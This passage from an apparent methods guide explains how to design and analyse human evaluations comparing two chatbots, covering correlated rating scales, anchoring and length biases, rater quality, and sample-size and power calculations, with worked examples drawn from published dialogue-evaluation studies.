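It depends on how closely the errors on the six scales are correlated. Here it makes no difference whether the correlation comes from halo error or from a real connection. If B happened to get easy conversations, it would look better on relevance and on helpfulness, even with perfect raters. When k scales are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of r, their average carries as much information as this number of independent scales:

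independent scales = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Six scales with a correlation of 0.75 carry as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.75), or 1.26, independent scales. Averaging all six would reduce the standard error of the difference between A and B only from 0.115 to 0.103. Adding more scales hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent scales can't exceed 1/0.75, or 1.33. In the data from Gan and colleagues, the correlations across conversations average 0.66, so the five scales carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

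The next table covers the case where A and B are equally good on all six qualities and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its last two columns give the probability of results that might impress a reader.

| Correlation between errors | Worth in independent scales | One chatbot leads on all six | At least one scale is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 29% | 21% |
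| 0.75 | 1.3 | 49% | 15% |

If the errors are correlated at 0.75, one chatbot will lead on all six scales about half the time by luck alone. A lead on all six is therefore weak evidence unless the differences are large compared with their standard errors.

The last column shows the risk of reporting only the scale that reached significance. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so running six tests raises the chance of getting at least one. Correlation between the scales lowers that chance, but at 15 per cent it is still three times the rate for a single test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six scales the threshold becomes 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and the invented study's p-value of 0.03 would no longer count as significant. This correction is stricter than necessary when scales are highly correlated.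 Naming one main scale before collecting data, as clinical trials do, avoids the need for it.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) shows how misleading a selective report could be. Lu and colleagues asked 38 people to rate replies in a negotiation exercise on six scales. Average ratings for the language model's replies and the human-written ones did not differ significantly on five scales, and the model did better on the sixth, use of background knowledge. A developer who published only that last result would make the model look better than the human writers. But when participants chose between the two replies directly, fewer than half preferred the model's in 20 of the 23 turns, and its ratings declined as the conversation went on. Lu and colleagues reported all of these results, so readers can judge the one favourable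 scale in context.

### Keeping the scores apart

The easiest remedy is to ask fewer questions. Müller and colleagues recommend asking about a few core qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness. This saves raters time and leaves fewer chances for a false positive, but it doesn't help them tell qualities apart.

Zhang and colleagues kept the questions on coherence, likability and topic depth, partly because each correlated at more than 0.75 with overall quality. This rule suited their aim of building an automatic measure of dialogue quality, but it favours the scales most likely to repeat raters' general impression. A developer who wants to know how two chatbots differ should therefore be wary of it.

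Another approach is to ask about one quality at a time. *Procedures in employment psychology* advises judges to rate everybody on one ability before moving on to the next. In *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), eight people with sales experience scored practice sales conversations on four qualities, entering each score separately and in random order so that the same scale didn't always come first. But raters who have read the whole conversation already have an opinion of it, which can still affect each score they enter.

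Withholding information from raters should work better, where possible. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest in which systems turned structured facts into sentences. Raters who judged overall quality saw the facts, but raters who judged naturalness saw only the sentences, so they couldn't mark down a fluent sentence for getting a fact wrong. A dialogue study could similarly have raters score grammar from isolated replies, but not relevance or consistency, which depend on the rest of the conversation.

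Using different raters for different qualities prevents one person's impression from affecting several scales. Any remaining correlation between the scales must come mostly from the conversations themselves, which makes the scores easier to interpret. In a small study, however, this leaves few raters for each quality. If the three raters in the invented study each scored one of three qualities, every result would depend on one person's taste.

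### Counting behaviours

A more ambitious remedy is to have raters mark specific behaviours instead of using broad scales. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces a method called ABC-Eval, in which a rater marks whether each of the chatbot's turns shows a particular behaviour. The 16 behaviours include ignoring what the user just said, contradicting an earlier statement and reacting inappropriately to someone's emotions. The researchers divided them into eight tasks. Before starting a task, raters practised on three specially written conversations, received corrections, and had to make very few mistakes on the third.

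To test the method, 46 students held a total of 400 conversations with four chatbots. Paid workers then evaluated the conversations in four ways: they marked behaviours, scored eight qualities for the whole conversation, scored the same qualities turn by turn, and compared conversations side by side.

Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on the scales or comparisons, though this may be partly due to the training. Together, the behaviours also best explained the quality ratings that the students had given. Finch and colleagues tested whether each measure added new information by removing the measures one at a time from a statistical model of those ratings. Most behaviours that were strongly related to quality added distinct information, as did many of the turn-by-turn scores, but the whole-conversation scores overlapped heavily.

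This is encouraging evidence for asking about each quality in a separate task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so. Raters scored all eight qualities of a whole conversation in one task, while each turn-by-turn quality had its own task. The turn-by-turn scores may have been more distinct because the questions were separate, because raters judged smaller pieces of text, or both.

The researchers also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each measure at the 0.05 level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. All six pairs differed in how often they made factual errors, and five differed in how often they contradicted themselves. Only one to three pairs differed on each whole-conversation scale, and zero to two on each side-by-side comparison. The tests for behaviours compared proportions of turns. If they treated turns from the same conversation as independent,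 they made the behaviour measures look more sensitive than they are.

A measure that separates chatbots well also doesn't necessarily capture what matters most to people. Factual errors were a poor predictor of how much the students liked a conversation, perhaps because they were rare. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors, but they separated only two pairs of chatbots. Depending on which of the 40 measures it chose, a developer could have reported anything from no differences to a difference between every pair.

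ABC-Eval also takes longer. Raters spent a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation labelling the final set of behaviours, compared with 2.8 minutes giving all eight whole-conversation scores. If the invented study's conversations were as long as these, which averaged 30 turns, its three raters would need about 76 hours in total instead of 14. Finch and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary 1-to-5 scale for overall quality and adding only the behaviours that matter to the research. For example, if the developer designed B to contradict itself less often, raters could give each conversation one overall score and count the contradictions.

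## How much do anchors, question format and order change the ratings?

Even raters who distinguish between different qualities may score the same conversation differently depending on how a study presents it. This affects a claim of improvement only if it changes the gap between the systems. If the presentation adds half a point to every rating in the invented study, chatbots A and B average 4.25 and 4.50, and the gap is still 0.25. If it adds half a point only to B's ratings, the gap triples to 0.75, even though B is no better.

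### Anchors

*Anchoring* happens when a number or example that people have just seen influences their next judgements. Despite the similar name, an *anchored scale* is a rating scale with its points described in words, such as the one Züfle and colleagues used, so that raters know what the numbers mean.

A clear case of an anchor that favours one system comes from grammar. Linguists often make test data by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether the starting point affects the corrections. Five students with months of experience worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student corrected labels that another had written from scratch, and two others corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG.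 The researchers then measured both parsers' accuracy against each set of corrected labels:

| Starting point for the corrections | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were equally accurate when the students had started from human labels, but each parser came out clearly ahead when the students had started from its output. Where the labels differed, the remaining student ranked them without knowing their source, and preferred the human-based ones in 57 to 64 per cent of cases. Starting from a parser's output therefore made the labels worse and made that parser falsely appear more accurate. A dialogue study would run the same risk if it used one of chatbot B's replies as its example of a good answer.

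### A reference answer worth 100

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, looked for anchoring in dialogue ratings. They asked 77 crowdworkers to rate the readability and coherence of 50 sets of replies from three simple chatbots, using any numbers they liked. Some raters also saw the human reply from the original Reddit conversation, presented as a reference answer with a value of 100 for both qualities. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or separate screens, which made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

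| | Reference hidden | Reference shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Both questions on one screen** | | |
| Mean rating | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Consistency, readability | 0.74 | 0.921 |
| Consistency, coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| **One question per screen** | | |
| Mean rating | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Consistency, readability | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| Consistency, coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 |

Mean ratings moved towards 100 in both layouts, as expected from anchoring. Consistency, measured with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth.

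The consistency figures almost certainly describe a whole group's average rating. When the researchers split the group of 22 into two halves, the coefficients fell about as much as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for an average of 11 raters. By the same formula, the rise from 0.151 to 0.727 corresponds to a rise from about 0.01 to 0.12 for a single rater, so one person's coherence score was mostly noise even with the reference.

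The 0.151 is also suspicious. The other group that saw no reference reached 0.76 for coherence, and the two groups were meant to differ only in the number of questions on the screen. Earlier research had found that separating the questions makes ratings more consistent, so the low figure may partly be due to chance in one group of 18 people. If so, the anchor affects consistency less than comparisons with that group suggest.

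Santhanam and colleagues call the study exploratory and point out that raters saw the number and the reference text together, so either could have caused the changes. The reference may also have calibrated the raters as well as biased them. People who can type any number have to invent their own scale, and a reference worth 100 gives them a common one. It also shows them what a sensible reply to an unfamiliar conversation looks like. The experiment had no independent measure of how coherent the replies were, so it can't separate calibration from bias.

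### Agreement without accuracy

A shared influence can raise agreement among raters without making their ratings more accurate. Suppose the developer of A and B shows a reference answer beside each conversation, and all three raters give extra credit to replies that resemble it. Suppose also that this resemblance is unrelated to quality and adds 0.20 to the variance between conversations. The reliability of the three raters' average then rises from 0.43 to 0.60, because the conversations now also differ in a feature that all the raters reward. But the correlation between that average and true quality falls from 0.65 to 0.55.

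Discarding ratings that disagree with the others can also make agreement look better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) started with a kappa of 0.49 for a data set of comparisons between chatbot replies. Kappa rose to 0.88 after they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs on which people still disagreed. This is a reasonable way to prepare training data, which was their purpose, but in a rating study the higher figure would hide how often people disagree about which reply is better.

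An anchor that lifts all ratings equally doesn't create a false improvement, because the gap between two systems stays the same. On a 1-to-5 scale the gap may even shrink, because ratings of 5 can't rise and the better system has more of them. But a reference answer favours whichever system's replies happen to resemble it more. Santhanam and colleagues pooled the ratings of their three chatbots, so their results don't show whether the reference changed the gaps between them.

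### Rating scales and rankings

In an earlier experiment, *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of asking about readability and coherence, with 40 workers for each. One group used a six-point scale. Two groups typed any number from 0 to 999 relative to a reference answer. For one of these groups the reference was always worth 100, and for the other an automatic measure set its value, which varied between conversations. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst.

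| Format | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Any number, reference worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Any number, reference value varies | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more reliable ratings than six-point scales or rankings. Both groups that used a continuous scale also had a numerical reference, so the higher reliability may have come from the scale, the reference or both.

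The last column gives a reason to be cautious about the most consistent format. Ratings of readability and coherence were almost unrelated on the six-point scale but closely related when the reference was worth 100. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest anchoring as a likely cause. If raters start from 100 for both qualities and adjust downwards, their two scores will be similar even when the qualities differ. A developer who chose this format for its consistency might be unable to tell which quality had improved.

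The ranking format prevents some raters from being stricter than others, because every rater must assign the same set of ranks. On the six-point scale, counting differences in leniency as error lowered the coefficient for readability from 0.75 to 0.59, but it did not change the coefficient for the rankings. However, ranks don't show how large the differences between replies are, or whether even the best reply is any good.

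### Five methods, one set of chatbots

The five methods that Smith and colleagues compared provide the best evidence on how much the choice of method can change a result. All the chatbots were versions of BlenderBot, from Facebook. Besides the smaller version (90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion) and the one without extra training on dialogue, the main version faced an otherwise identical chatbot with no minimum reply length. The table shows how often the main version won when the question was which chatbot the rater would prefer for a long conversation:

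| Method | Length contest | Size contest | Training contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies during a live conversation | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two finished conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two finished self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Score each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score a whole conversation with one chatbot | 58% | 60% | 71% |

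In the length contest, the main version had a very large advantage when raters saw both chatbots side by side and a small one when they scored one chatbot at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are much easier to notice side by side. This makes side-by-side comparison more sensitive, but not necessarily more valid, because most people use one chatbot at a time. The figures of 55 and 58 per cent from scoring chatbots separately may be closer to what users would experience.

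Some of the difference comes from the calculation. Smith and colleagues converted scores for single chatbots into win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings of each and checking which were higher. These ratings may come from people who differ in leniency, which adds noise and pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent. This can't explain all of the difference, because in the size contest the single-chatbot methods gave the main version a slightly larger advantage than the comparisons did.

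The rule for adding up the choices also mattered. In the training contest, the main version won 80 per cent of the choices between live replies, or 82 per cent when the first reply was left out. Smith and colleagues then counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that had won more of the remaining five replies, which raised the figure to 93 per cent. A best-of-five rule exaggerates any advantage. A chatbot with an independent 82 per cent chance of winning each reply would win about 96 per cent of conversations. Smith and colleagues picked these rules to separate the chatbots as clearly as possible, which suits a study of methods. But a developer who tried several rules and published the most favourable result could make a clear advantage look overwhelming without collecting new data.

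Side-by-side comparison can reveal differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show, but it isn't always the more sensitive method. In Wang and colleagues' data, people consistently preferred one reply in 45.5 per cent of the pairs whose replies had the same helpfulness score. But when Finch and colleagues measured overall quality, scores for each turn found significant differences between four of their six pairs of chatbots, while whole-conversation scores and side-by-side comparisons each found one.

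### Late replies and different days

Late replies had more weight in Smith and colleagues' overall scores, possibly because of a *recency effect*, the tendency to give more weight to what one encountered last. But late replies might also deserve more weight, since they show whether a chatbot has kept track of the conversation. Raters also gave the overall score right after scoring the last reply, which could have made those two scores more similar.

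Giving late replies extra weight favours the system that finishes better. In the size contest, raters preferred the main version's first reply only 26 per cent of the time, possibly because it seldom opened with "Hi" or "Hello", but they preferred its sixth reply 62 per cent of the time. The main version would therefore look better in a study that gave more weight to the end of the conversation than in one that weighted all replies equally. These conversations all had six replies. If one system's conversations are longer than another's, the last reply raters see will also come from a different stage of the conversation.

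Scores for single chatbots depended strongly on the day of collection, which Smith and colleagues attribute to changes in who was available to work, so they tested all four chatbots at the same time. If raters score both chatbots on each day, the day of collection shifts both chatbots' scores equally. But if the developer compares new ratings of B with old ratings of A, B may win only because its raters were more generous. Even if the same three raters score both chatbots, rating all 50 of A's conversations before any of B's can bias the comparison, because practice, boredom or a gradual change in standards will affect the two sets of scores differently. Mixing the conversations in random order prevents this.

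### First place and second place

When two replies appear side by side, some raters may favour a position. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared pairs of replies on five criteria. Excluding ties, they preferred reply A in 58 to 64 per cent of judgements on every criterion except safety. But in Wang and colleagues' data, the second reply won more often than the first (41.6 per cent of pairs against 36.5 per cent).

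Neither result proves that position caused the preference. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a better test, in which people judged pairs of answers in both orders. If a rater's choice changes when the answers swap places, position is probably affecting it.

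If raters prefer one position and the same system always occupies it, that system will look better than it is. If A and B are equally good, but 20 per cent of choices go to the first reply regardless of what it says, B will win 60 per cent of choices by always coming first: that 20 per cent plus half of the other 80. Randomising the order, as Smith and colleagues did, gives both systems the same benefit, so the position-based choices add noise but favour neither system. They also shrink real differences. If B would win 70 per cent of choices on merit, it will win 0.5 × 20 + 0.7 × 80, or 66 per cent, so the study will understate its advantage.

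### Length and confident style

Randomisation can't remove a preference for long replies if one system always writes more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Each person rated up to four models' answers to the same opening message, so the researchers could separate differences between replies from differences between people or requests. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more points, and the same increase in the use of lists and headings with 1.93 more. The median reply was 57 words long, so the result may not apply to systems that already write at length.

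Other evidence also suggests that raters prefer longer replies. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the longer reply in 60.2 per cent of comparisons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. Voters favoured replies that were longer, more heavily formatted or more confident, and slightly disfavoured replies that admitted uncertainty.

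Longer replies may contain more useful information, so people are not necessarily wrong to prefer them. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, so some of the preference is probably a matter of taste. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers people preferred in medical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical qualities. A developer who used such comparisons to choose a medical chatbot could pick the less safe one.

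*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had been used to write at three levels of quality. The lawyers either compared the documents in pairs or scored them against a detailed list of criteria. They favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time when comparing but only 54.2 per cent when scoring. The better documents also tended to be longer. To measure how much of the preference was linked to length, the researchers made new versions of the weaker documents to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The researchers estimate that length was associated with about 66 per cent of the original advantage above chance.

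If that share applied to all the comparisons, the 66.9 per cent would fall to about 56 per cent once the effect of length was removed. The difference may not all be bias, because a thorough legal document often has to be long, but the 66.9 per cent does not prove that the lawyers recognised better legal reasoning.

A difference in length or style can consistently favour one system, and recruiting more raters makes the result more precise without removing that effect. If B writes twice as much as A, its lead of 0.25 might come entirely from length. The developer could make A's replies longer, or B's shorter, and repeat the comparison. If B's lead disappears, it came from length, and the developer can ask whether users want longer replies.

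### Raters who stop trying

Tired or careless raters usually make a real difference harder to see. If one of the three raters in the invented study gives every conversation a 4, and the other two favour B by 0.25, B's average lead falls to 0.17. Identical answers don't prove carelessness, though. In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, 33 people said that all seven qualities of a chatbot's replies were equally important to them, and some may have meant it.

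Wang and colleagues tried to prevent lazy answers by not letting raters call two valid replies equally good. This makes raters look harder for differences, but a rater who sees none still has to choose. Choosing at random favors neither system, but choosing the longer reply favors the system that writes more, even if its answers are no better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may partly explain why their lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes to score one document.

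Speed is an unreliable sign of carelessness. Santhanam and Shaikh, and their 2020 study with Karduni, report that workers who took less time than average were often more consistent. But the faster group was usually larger, and larger groups have more reliable averages. In the 2020 study, the only fast and slow groups of equal size had similar consistency for readability, at 0.86 and 0.83. That study also gives conflicting counts of fast and slow workers, so it is weak evidence that working quickly improves consistency.

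Smith and colleagues removed workers for problems such as averaging fewer than three words per message, repeatedly sending their first message or using offensive language. Before the live comparisons, workers also had to pick the better reply in each of four pairs with an obvious answer. One of the wrong replies, an irrelevant remark about walking a dog, is longer than the right one, so a worker who always picked the longer reply would fail.

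## How many judgements does it take to detect an improvement?

A study that collects too few judgements can miss a real improvement, even with careful raters and a fair presentation. *Power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80 per cent, which leaves at most a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

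Two formulas give the number of judgements a study needs, one for ratings and one for head-to-head choices. Both assume that judgements are independent, which makes the invented study look more powerful than it is.

### Ratings on a scale

The standard error of the difference between chatbots A and B is 0.115 points, so the observed difference must exceed 1.96 × 0.115, or 0.226 points, to be significant. If B really is 0.25 points better and the developer ran the study many times, the observed differences would scatter around 0.25, and about 58 per cent of them would exceed 0.226. The study's power is therefore 58 per cent.

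For 80 per cent power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that four fifths of the results land above it. With n ratings per system, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. Solving for n gives:

ratings per system = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations.

| True difference (d) | Ratings per system for 80% power |
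|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of ratings you need. With 150 ratings per system, the invented study has 80 per cent power only if B is at least 0.32 points better.

Finch and colleagues made the same calculation for their four chatbots. With 100 conversations per chatbot and a standard deviation of 1, they had 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.40. Their comparison of methods used 32 conversations per chatbot, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.70. This helps explain why whole-conversation quality scores distinguished only one pair of chatbots.

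The number of ratings needed depends as much on the standard deviation as on the difference between systems. Finch and colleagues cite standard deviations from 0.8 to 1.3 points in earlier dialogue research. To detect a difference of 0.25 points, a developer would need about 161 ratings per system if the standard deviation were 0.8 and 425 if it were 1.3.

Some researchers plan their sample size around the effect they expect. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how a chatbot's manner affects its users, cites previously reported effects of 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations on trust and satisfaction. The researchers calculated that detecting a difference of 0.3 would take 170 to 180 people per group, and recruited 470 people for three groups. If the groups were equal, each had about 157 people, enough for 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.32. For a difference of 0.25, the power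 would be only about 60 per cent.

### Head-to-head choices

When raters choose between two systems, the *preference margin* takes the place of d. It is the distance of a system's true win rate from 50 per cent, so a system that wins 60 per cent of the time has a margin of 0.10. For 90 per cent power:

judgements = 2.63 / margin²

For 80 per cent power, 1.96 replaces 2.63.

| True win rate | Margin | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
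|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

These counts include only decisive judgements, in which the rater picked a winner. If raters can call a tie, the study has to collect more judgements in total.

### What studies in 2019 could detect

Underpowered rating studies were common before the current generation of chatbots. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) covers 117 comparisons between ratings of a new model and ratings of the best existing one, taken from 41 papers at a large 2019 conference on language processing. In 69 per cent of the comparisons, researchers tested 100 items or fewer. They most often collected three ratings per item, though about a third of the experiments did not report this number.

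Card and colleagues ran simulations to find out what this design could detect. From several large data sets, they estimated how much scores varied between items, between raters, and in how each rater responded to each system. They used these estimates to generate artificial studies with a known true difference, then counted how many showed a significant result. This method works for designs that are too complicated for a formula.

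With the variation in most of the data sets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80 per cent power unless the true difference was about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a very large improvement. Even with unusually low variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale took ten or more raters per item.

Three ratings of 100 items make 300 ratings per system. With a standard deviation of 1, the simple formula puts the detectable difference at only 0.23 points, compared with 0.8. Most of the gap comes from rater-by-system variation, which three people are too few to average out. The 0.8 figure depends on the large data sets Card and colleagues could get, which included translations and summaries. But it is good evidence that the usual design could detect only large differences.

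### How common are near-ties?

The number of judgements a developer needs depends on how different real systems are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined this for pairs of language models in two collections of human preferences: Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, and MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts. Lee called a pair a near-tie if its margin was 0.10 or less, and calculated how many judgements were needed for 90 per cent power.

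| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin, all pairs | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Judgements needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Near-ties | 6 (18%) | 3 (20%) |
| Median margin, near-ties | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Judgements needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Most comparisons in the table have large margins, although Lee writes in the abstract that most are small. In the median Arena pair, the better model won 82 per cent of the time, and about 26 judgements would be enough to detect that. Near-ties need many more judgements, about 500 for the median one. A margin of exactly 0.10 needs about 263, so Lee's claim that a margin of 0.10 or less implies at least 500 is too high for some of these pairs.

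Near-ties are probably more common in a developer's own work than in this sample. Lee included only Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive judgements, and notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more of them. A developer comparing a chatbot with last month's version is less likely to see a win rate of 82 per cent. In a third collection, where people judged computer code, 27 of 66 pairs were near-ties, although some of those margins come from as few as ten judgements.

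All these numbers are also best cases, because Lee left out ties. Voters called a tie in about 21 per cent of comparisons between closely matched Arena models, so 506 decisive judgements would take about 640 comparisons.

Lee argues that carefully chosen prompts produce larger margins, and suggests switching to them when a study would otherwise be too expensive. The evidence is mixed. When Lee compared the collections at equal numbers of judgements, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench. But MT-Bench's median margin was smaller than the Arena's, and so were the margins of its closest pairs. Using a narrower set of prompts also limits what a study can show, since B might be better on those prompts but no better for users in general.

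### Planning from a pilot

Lee advises developers to collect 30 to 100 decisive judgements first, calculate the margin, and put it into the formula. In Lee's example, one model wins 56 per cent of 50 judgements, a margin of 0.06, so the full study needs about 731 judgements.

Fifty judgements give very little information about a margin this small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate runs from roughly 42 to 70 per cent. To detect an improvement, the study needs about 66 judgements if the true rate is 70 per cent, but more than 26,000 if it is 51 per cent. If the true rate is below 50 per cent, the other model is better.

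Pilot studies that overestimate the win rate by chance also lead to main studies that are too small. Suppose B's true win rate is 55 per cent, so the main study needs 1,052 judgements. More than a quarter of pilots with 50 judgements will find a win rate of 60 per cent or higher, and the formula then gives a sample size of 263 at most. With 263 judgements, the main study has only about 37 per cent power.

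Lee defends pilots with the finding that margins from the first 50 judgements correlated at 0.93 with the final margins across Arena pairs. This is convincing evidence that a pilot can distinguish easy comparisons from hard ones, but not that it can distinguish a margin of 0.03 from one of 0.08. When some pairs have margins as large as 0.3 or 0.4, the correlation across pairs can be high even if the small margins are badly measured.

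It is safer to base the number of judgements on the *smallest difference worth detecting*, which is the smallest improvement that would matter to users. The developer chooses it before collecting data, as researchers do in clinical trials. If a win rate of 55 per cent is the lowest that would justify replacing A, the study needs 1,052 judgements for 90 per cent power, whatever the pilot showed. A pilot is still useful for estimating the standard deviation or the share of ties.

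### Two recommended sample sizes

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) had workers talk to two chatbots at once and judge both replies at every turn. In one version workers had to choose the better reply, and in the other they could approve both, one or neither. To detect a minimum difference of 0.1 with 80 per cent power, the researchers calculated that they needed 196 turns for the forced choice and 667 for the other version. Conversations lasted about ten turns, so the 196 turns came from only about 20 conversations.

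The figure of 196 turns is correct for a win rate of 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe it as the number for a difference of 0.1 between the two chatbots' win rates, but at 60 to 40 the win rates differ by 0.2. A difference of 0.1 is a 55-to-45 split, which takes 785 turns to detect. A developer who used 196 turns to detect that split would have about 29 per cent power.

The calculation also assumes that turns are independent. Liu and colleagues checked whether a chatbot chosen in one turn had an advantage in the next, and found no consistent pattern. This partly supports the assumption, but 20 conversations are a small sample of people and topics.

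Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, reached a similar-looking number with a different method. They let pairs of chatbots talk to each other, mixed in conversations between humans, and asked crowdworkers whether each speaker was a human or a bot. The winner of each pair was the bot that passed for human more often. They collected 45 conversations for each pair, ranked the bots repeatedly from random subsets, and looked for the smallest subset size that gave the same ranking at least 95 per cent of the time. One of their three groups of bots needed 33 conversations per pair, and the other two needed more than 40.

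This criterion doesn't measure statistical power, because all the subsets came from the same 45 conversations. If the researchers drew without replacement, any two subsets of 40 shared at least 35 conversations. Such subsets will usually agree with each other, even if 45 new conversations would give a different ranking.

The bots also differed a great deal. Two workers judged each conversation at each of three lengths, so 33 conversations produced 198 judgements per pair. In the group where 33 conversations were enough, about three quarters of the judgements were ties, leaving roughly 48 decisive ones. By the formula, 48 judgements give 80 per cent power only for win rates of about 70 per cent or more. Win rates in that group ran from 67 to 93 per cent, so most pairs were easy to separate.

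In another group, judgements between two bots split 54 to 46. The ranking kept changing because of this pair, and when Deriu and colleagues dropped either bot, 25 conversations per pair were enough for a stable ranking. Confirming a true 54-to-46 split would take about 1,225 decisive judgements. Deriu and colleagues rightly conclude that the number of conversations needed depends on which bots are compared. Their time estimate is less convincing, because they allow 16 minutes of rating per pair, based on 40 judgements of 24 seconds each, but 40 conversations with six judgements each would take 96 minutes.

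A sample of 20 or 40 conversations is suitable when the systems differ greatly. A developer trying to demonstrate a modest improvement would need many more.

### Stopping early

An ordinary test no longer limits false positives to 5 per cent if the developer, to save money, checks the results as they come in and stops once the difference is significant. If A and B are equally good and the developer tests at five evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 14 per cent. Liu and colleagues criticise Smith and colleagues for collecting conversations until the results were significant.

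Other tests allow repeated checking. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a running score for each model, measuring the evidence that it is the better of the two. Both scores start at 1. Each judgement in a model's favour multiplies its score by a number above 1, and each judgement against it by a number below 1. The study stops when either score reaches 20. The probability of declaring the worse model the winner is then at most 1/20, or 5 per cent, however often anyone checks the scores.

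The researchers tested this on three existing collections of preferences. By stopping early and allowing more error in the comparisons that needed many judgements to settle, they ranked all the models with about 7 to 22 per cent of the available judgements. These rankings fitted the data nearly as well as rankings based on all the judgements. However, nobody had designed the full data sets to be as small as possible, so the reduction would be smaller relative to a well-planned study of fixed size.

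Early stopping helps most when the difference is large. For a true win rate of 55 per cent, the method's theory still implies an average of roughly 600 judgements with randomly drawn prompts. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also used a language model to pick the prompts most likely to reveal a difference. Choosing prompts this way required fewer judgements than drawing them at random in only 57 to 59 per cent of trials. The modest gain fits Lee's mathematical result that no way of distributing the judgements helps much if the difference between two systems is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt.

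### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results likely to exaggerate an improvement. In the invented study, only differences above 0.226 points are significant. If B is really 0.10 points better, any significant result in its favour must show more than twice the true improvement.

Card and colleagues discuss this problem, which statisticians call a *Type M error* (M for magnitude). A *Type S error* (S for sign) is a significant result in the wrong direction. The next table gives the risks for a study with the same standard error as the invented one.

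| True advantage of B | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration when significant | Share of significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 5.5 times | 12% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 2.8 times | 2% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 1.3 times | almost none |
| 0.32 | 79% | 1.1 times | almost none |

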